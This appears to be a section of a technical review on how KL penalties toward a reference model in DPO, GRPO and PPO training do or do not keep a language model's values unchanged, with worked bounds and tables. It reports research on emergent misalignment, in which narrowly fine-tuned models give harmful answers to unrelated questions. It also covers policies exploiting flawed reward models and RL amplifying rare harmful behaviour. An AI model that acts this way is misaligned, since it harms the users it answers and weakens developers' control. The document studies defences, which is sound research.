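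The two studies therefore don't establish that either DPO or GRPO generally influences values more. In the study by Ali and colleagues, DPO had informative pairs, while GRPO had a reward of uncertain quality. In *BiasGRPO*, GRPO had a reward model that could score any response, while the offline method used a loss that stopped rewarding progress at a set margin. A developer choosing an algorithm for a contested topic would learn more from checking the quality of the training signal and the form of the loss than from either study's ranking.

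### Changes in values that nobody targeted

Training on one value often changes others. In the DPO runs by Ali and colleagues, models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 6.8 percentage points in emotional awareness. Models trained only on emotional awareness ratings gained 8.3 points, which is not significantly more, and their toxicity fell by about 0.15.

The researchers nevertheless report that models trained on different demographic groups' ratings differed only in the quality being trained. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's. Both findings can be true, because training on either group's ratings may make a rude model more considerate in general. That shared effect would appear in a comparison with the untrained model but cancel out in a comparison between the two groups.

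A general tendency of this kind could also explain the Olmo results, where many values moved together with refusal. The same researchers tested models fine-tuned on narrow datasets, including one of faulty computer code, and found that values changed in every case. Training on the faulty code lowered some safety-related values even though the prompts were ordinary programming requests. A similarity measure based only on the text of the examples failed to predict these changes, but one based on the model's internal activations predicted them moderately well. How far the changes spread therefore seems to depend on how the model represents the data as well as on what the data contains.

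Political opinions spread less completely to questions that the training hadn't covered. Liu and colleagues found that the models still moved toward the group the data favoured on these questions, mostly as that group's share of the data rose from 30% to 70%. Beyond that range, adding more of one side's answers made little further difference. Measuring the full shift requires testing both trained and new questions, because the models also moved on the new ones, but by less.

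Liu and colleagues also used their opinionated Llama models as teachers for three smaller models. The training data contained ordinary tasks and no explicit opinion questions, but the students still acquired the teachers' preferences. If a developer used such a student as both the starting point and the reference for preference training, a strong KL penalty would help preserve a political leaning that nobody had meant to teach it.

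## Does staying close to the reference model keep its values unchanged?

Staying close to the reference model keeps its values unchanged only if the distance is very small, and only on the prompts where developers measure it. A KL divergence of half a nat allows a stance to shift by almost 50 percentage points, and many preference-optimization runs end with a larger divergence. But a large divergence doesn't prove that values have changed, because it can come entirely from style and length.

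### How far a stance can move

The KL divergence between two models' responses is the sum of a part from changes in stance and a part from how the models word each stance. The wording part can't be negative, so the KL divergence between the stance distributions can't exceed the divergence between the full response distributions.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on probabilities. On a single prompt,

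change in a stance's probability ≤ √(KL / 2)

At 0.5 nats, the limit is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. A policy can come close to this limit, since raising a stance from 33% to 81% of answers takes only 0.49 nats. The inequality holds for either direction of the KL. If the KL is averaged over several prompts, the same formula limits the average change.

The table applies the formula to KL values from earlier sections. The GRPO figures come from *Retaining by Doing*, and the PPO figures are the targets that Ziegler and colleagues set for 24-token story continuations.

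| Method | KL | Largest possible change in a stance |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Best of four samples | 0.636 | 0.56 |
| GRPO on general knowledge, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.1 | no useful limit |
| PPO for vivid or happy stories | 6 or 10 | no useful limit |

At a KL divergence of 2 nats or more, the formula allows a probability to change by 1 or more, so it rules nothing out. The smallest divergence at which a policy can always take a given stance is −ln p, where p is the probability that the reference model takes it. With 6 nats, a policy could therefore always take a stance that its reference took once in 400 answers.

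These are limits rather than predictions, and there is no obvious reason why training on general knowledge would change a model's answers about immigration. But even a mild procedure can produce most of the shift the limits allow when the reward favours one side. Suppose a model opposes a proposal in 37% of its answers, and a scorer that always prefers opposing answers picks the best of four. The selected answers will oppose the proposal 84% of the time.

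To guarantee that no stance moves by more than 5 percentage points on a prompt, a developer would have to keep the KL on that prompt below 0.005 nats, about a hundredth of the smallest value in the table.

### KL spent on style and length

Suppose preference training teaches a model to open every answer with a bold heading, which its reference did once in a thousand answers. This moves it ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. Suppose the model also learns to write three more paragraphs, each at a point where the reference would have stopped half the time. This adds 3 × ln 2, or 2.1 nats. The model is now 9 nats from its reference, yet it may support and oppose the same proposals as before.

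*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* provides some evidence on how much of the divergence from the reference model is associated with response length. For responses from trained models, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the log-ratio, ln [policy(y)/reference(y)], to length. Length explained more of the variation in log-ratio in smaller models and in runs with tighter KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data.

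The fit probably overstates the role of length. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and the average token's contribution is positive on the policy's own responses. Longer responses therefore tend to have larger log-ratios even if the policy has no preference for length.

If the hypothesis is right, though, a tight budget doesn't necessarily keep a model's values unchanged. Length may be easier to learn than stance in ordinary preference data. But in the synthetic pairs that Bhatia and colleagues used, the two responses differ most clearly in stance, so training could use most of a small budget to change the model's stance.

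Lambert describes a more modest use of the total KL divergence. Researchers watch it during training because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the divergence comes from changes in headings or in opinions.

### Prompts the penalty never sees

PPO and GRPO compute their penalty on responses to the training prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, a KL of 0.005 nats limits only how much the model's answers to mathematics problems have changed. Its answers about abortion may have changed more, because every update changes weights that the model uses for both.

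A developer could easily extend the penalty to value questions. Computing the KL term requires only the policy's responses and the two models' probabilities, not labels or rewards, so a training run could include these questions solely to measure and penalize drift on them.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a penalty covering every possible situation might not be enough for a very capable system. They study a reference model that has learned to imitate people the developers trust. In a situation unlike any in its training data, even an ideal imitator can't predict with certainty what those people would do, so it gives some probability to behaviour they would never choose. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that behaviour.

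A policy can adopt harmful behavior while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose the reference model imitates people and assigns 0.1% probability to the hypothesis that, after some unprecedented event, they would follow a particular harmful rule. A policy that always follows the rule after that event has a KL of at most 6.9 nats from the imitator, however long it continues, because the imitator would assign the rule a high probability once it had been followed a few times. In Cohen and colleagues' main theorem, the KL bound depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

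The theorem concerns ideal predictors, and the researchers say current systems are too weak to show this exact failure. But they found signs of the same tendency when they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning. They propose a reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain, but there is no practical way to build their version yet.

### What a penalty prevents in narrow fine-tuning

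Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples such as insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, tests whether a penalty on one set of prompts protects behaviour on others. The experiments use supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs, and they measure harmful answers rather than positions on contested questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. In some runs, they added a KL penalty toward the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1, computed on the harmful training examples. They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to its training, as well as new questions from the field it was trained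 on. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage it rated harmful but coherent.

| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Trained field, no penalty | Trained field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

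The penalty cut harmful answers to unrelated questions by 90% to 92%, although it wasn't applied to those questions during training. It also cut the behaviour the training was meant to teach by 31% to 62%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same across all four datasets. The intended behaviour was harmful here, so a company offering fine-tuning might want to remove it, but the penalty works the same way when the intended behaviour is useful.

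Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activations in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This may explain the protection, because a penalty that resists the shift on one set would also resist it on the other.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on each combination of three subjects and four tasks, such as giving financial advice or summarizing medical texts. Harmful behaviour spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. If opinions spread the same way, a developer who trains a model to give advice on one subject should check its stances when it gives advice on others, even distant ones.

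### What the penalty costs

How much the KL penalty limited learning depended heavily on the task. Kaczér and colleagues created arithmetic problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 30% to 38% on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the penalty, it stayed at zero or 1%, the same as before training.

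The coefficient alone doesn't explain such a complete failure. Suppose the original model gave the right token a probability of 0.001, and both parts of the loss were averaged over the same tokens. At a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal model would still give that token a probability above 0.9. The penalty may have been stronger than its coefficient suggests, or the runs may have ended before the models learned the new rules.

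The penalty reduced performance less on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language spoken by about 70,000 people, the model scored zero before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. When trained with GRPO on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one.

Other methods protected the model with less loss of the trained behaviour. The best method in Kaczér and colleagues' tests added 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned it a much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions to between 0.3% and 1.5% and left the trained behaviour almost intact. The added examples address the coverage problem directly by showing the model how to behave outside the trained field.

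Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, anchored only a few of the model's internal features. They identified 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and remove misalignment, then added a penalty that applied only when training pushed those features in the harmful direction, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Across six kinds of narrow training, this reduced broad misalignment by 93%, with a 4% relative loss in the intended behaviour. KL regularization gave less protection at comparable task performance. But when training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, apparently through features that the penalty didn't cover.

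Stopping training early may give much of the same protection without a reference model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), five of the seven runs that became misaligned had an earlier checkpoint that was still aligned and had learned at least 90% of the task. Seven runs are too few to estimate how often this would work, and choosing the checkpoint requires a test that detects the unwanted change.

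Such tests can mislead when responses differ in length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues also found that good examples from almost any subject and task restored a model's good behaviour, and it would be worth repeating their experiment with matched lengths.

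### What a strong anchor preserves

A strong anchor is useful if the SFT model's values are better than the reward model's. Suppose the SFT model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests, and a flawed reward model scores harmful answers 1 point higher than safe ones. At the optimum of PPO's objective, the trained model gives harmful answers 45% of the time if beta is 0.5, and almost always if beta is 0.05.

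Now suppose the SFT model gives harmful answers 90% of the time and a sound reward model scores them 1 point lower than harmless ones. A beta of 0.5 leaves the model harmful 55% of the time, while a beta of 0.05 removes nearly all the harmful answers. This case mirrors the previous one because the penalty adds the reward difference, divided by beta, to the reference's log-odds, whichever of the two is right. Yang and colleagues warn for the same reason that the optimal policy can inherit a wrong preference from its reference.

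One reason to trust the SFT model is that developers can read the examples they train it on, whereas a reward model's errors may appear only after a policy has learned to exploit them. Lambert also writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues found no such benefit.

However, many of an SFT model's values are unintended results of its training data. If the WildChat models learned their neutrality from GPT-3.5's evasive replies, a large beta would preserve it as strongly as a position the developers had chosen.

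A strong KL penalty isn't always the best way to preserve the SFT model's strengths. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.2 during PPO only partly reduced the loss of existing skills, while averaging model weights gave a much better trade-off between preference reward and those skills. The comparison covered skills, so it is unclear whether averaging would preserve opinions equally well.

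### References that lack the wanted behaviour

Anchoring causes a different problem if the reference almost never does what the developers want. Cha and Cho isolated this problem in an artificial setting with no language and a perfect reward function. The possible behaviours were points on a plane, grouped into eight clusters, and the reward was highest at the centre of one cluster. They compared a reference with six clusters to a compressed one with three or four, using PPO, GRPO and DPO with 20 random seeds per setting.

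Models that learned from the broader reference and were compressed afterwards reached the target more reliably than models compressed first. Longer training didn't solve this problem for the models compressed first. With KL coefficients of 1 or more, they sometimes covered more of the eight clusters but lost the one that earned the reward. This fits the formula for PPO's optimum, in which a behaviour with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward lead of 13.8 to reach half of all responses if the KL coefficient, beta, is 1, compared with 0.69 if beta is 0.05.

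The compressed model served as both the reference and the starting point, and it had fewer clusters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure came from the penalty. Cha and Cho's language-model test has the same problem, because the broader model had 360 million parameters and the compressed one had 135 million. Starting from the compressed model but using the broader one as the reference would help separate the causes.

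Cha and Cho also argue that DPO gives almost no gradient to pairs whose chosen response is missing from the reference model. This can't be true at the start of training if the run begins from the reference model, because DPO then gives every pair the same weight.

The practical remedy for a contested question is to make the wanted answer reasonably common before preference training begins. If an SFT model never presents both sides of the abortion debate, adding a few hundred balanced examples to the SFT data would lead it to produce some balanced answers, which an on-policy method could then reward. The examples would also change the reference model, so the penalty for moving away from it would help keep the new behaviour.

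### Replacing the reference during training

Developers often train in several rounds, and some use the model from one round as the reference for the next. Cha and Cho note that this can produce a better final policy. It also helps reinforce rare behaviour, because an answer that becomes more common in one round is easier to reinforce in the next.

Small changes accumulate when each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference. At the optimum of PPO's objective, each round shifts the log-odds between two responses by their reward difference divided by beta. After n rounds with the same reward and beta, the total shift is n times as large, the same as at the optimum of a single run with beta divided by n.

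Suppose an SFT model opposes a proposal in 10% of its answers, opposing answers earn 0.05 more reward, and beta is 0.1. The table shows each round's optimum if the reference is always the previous round's model.

| Round | Share of answers that oppose | KL from the previous model | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.015 nats | 0.015 nats |
| 5 | 58% | 0.031 nats | 0.69 nats |
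| 10 | 94% | 0.008 nats | 1.96 nats |

No round moves the policy more than 0.031 nats from its current reference, and the ten rounds add up to only 0.21 nats. Yet the final model is 1.96 nats from the SFT model and has reversed its position. If the SFT model had remained the reference, the optimum would have stayed at 15% in every round.

A developer can't measure how far a model has moved overall by adding up the KL divergence from each round, because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two points can't exceed the length of a route through a third. In an extreme case from Cohen and colleagues, a trusted policy never takes an action that its imitator takes 1% of the time. The trusted policy's KL from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the trusted policy.

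If the rewards for two stances are exactly equal, replacing the reference need not cause drift, because each round's optimum preserves the ratio of their probabilities. In practice, sampling noise and incomplete training can leave errors, and a new reference carries them into the next round. Developers who update the reference can still catch this drift by keeping the original SFT model and comparing its answers to a fixed set of value questions with those of every later model.
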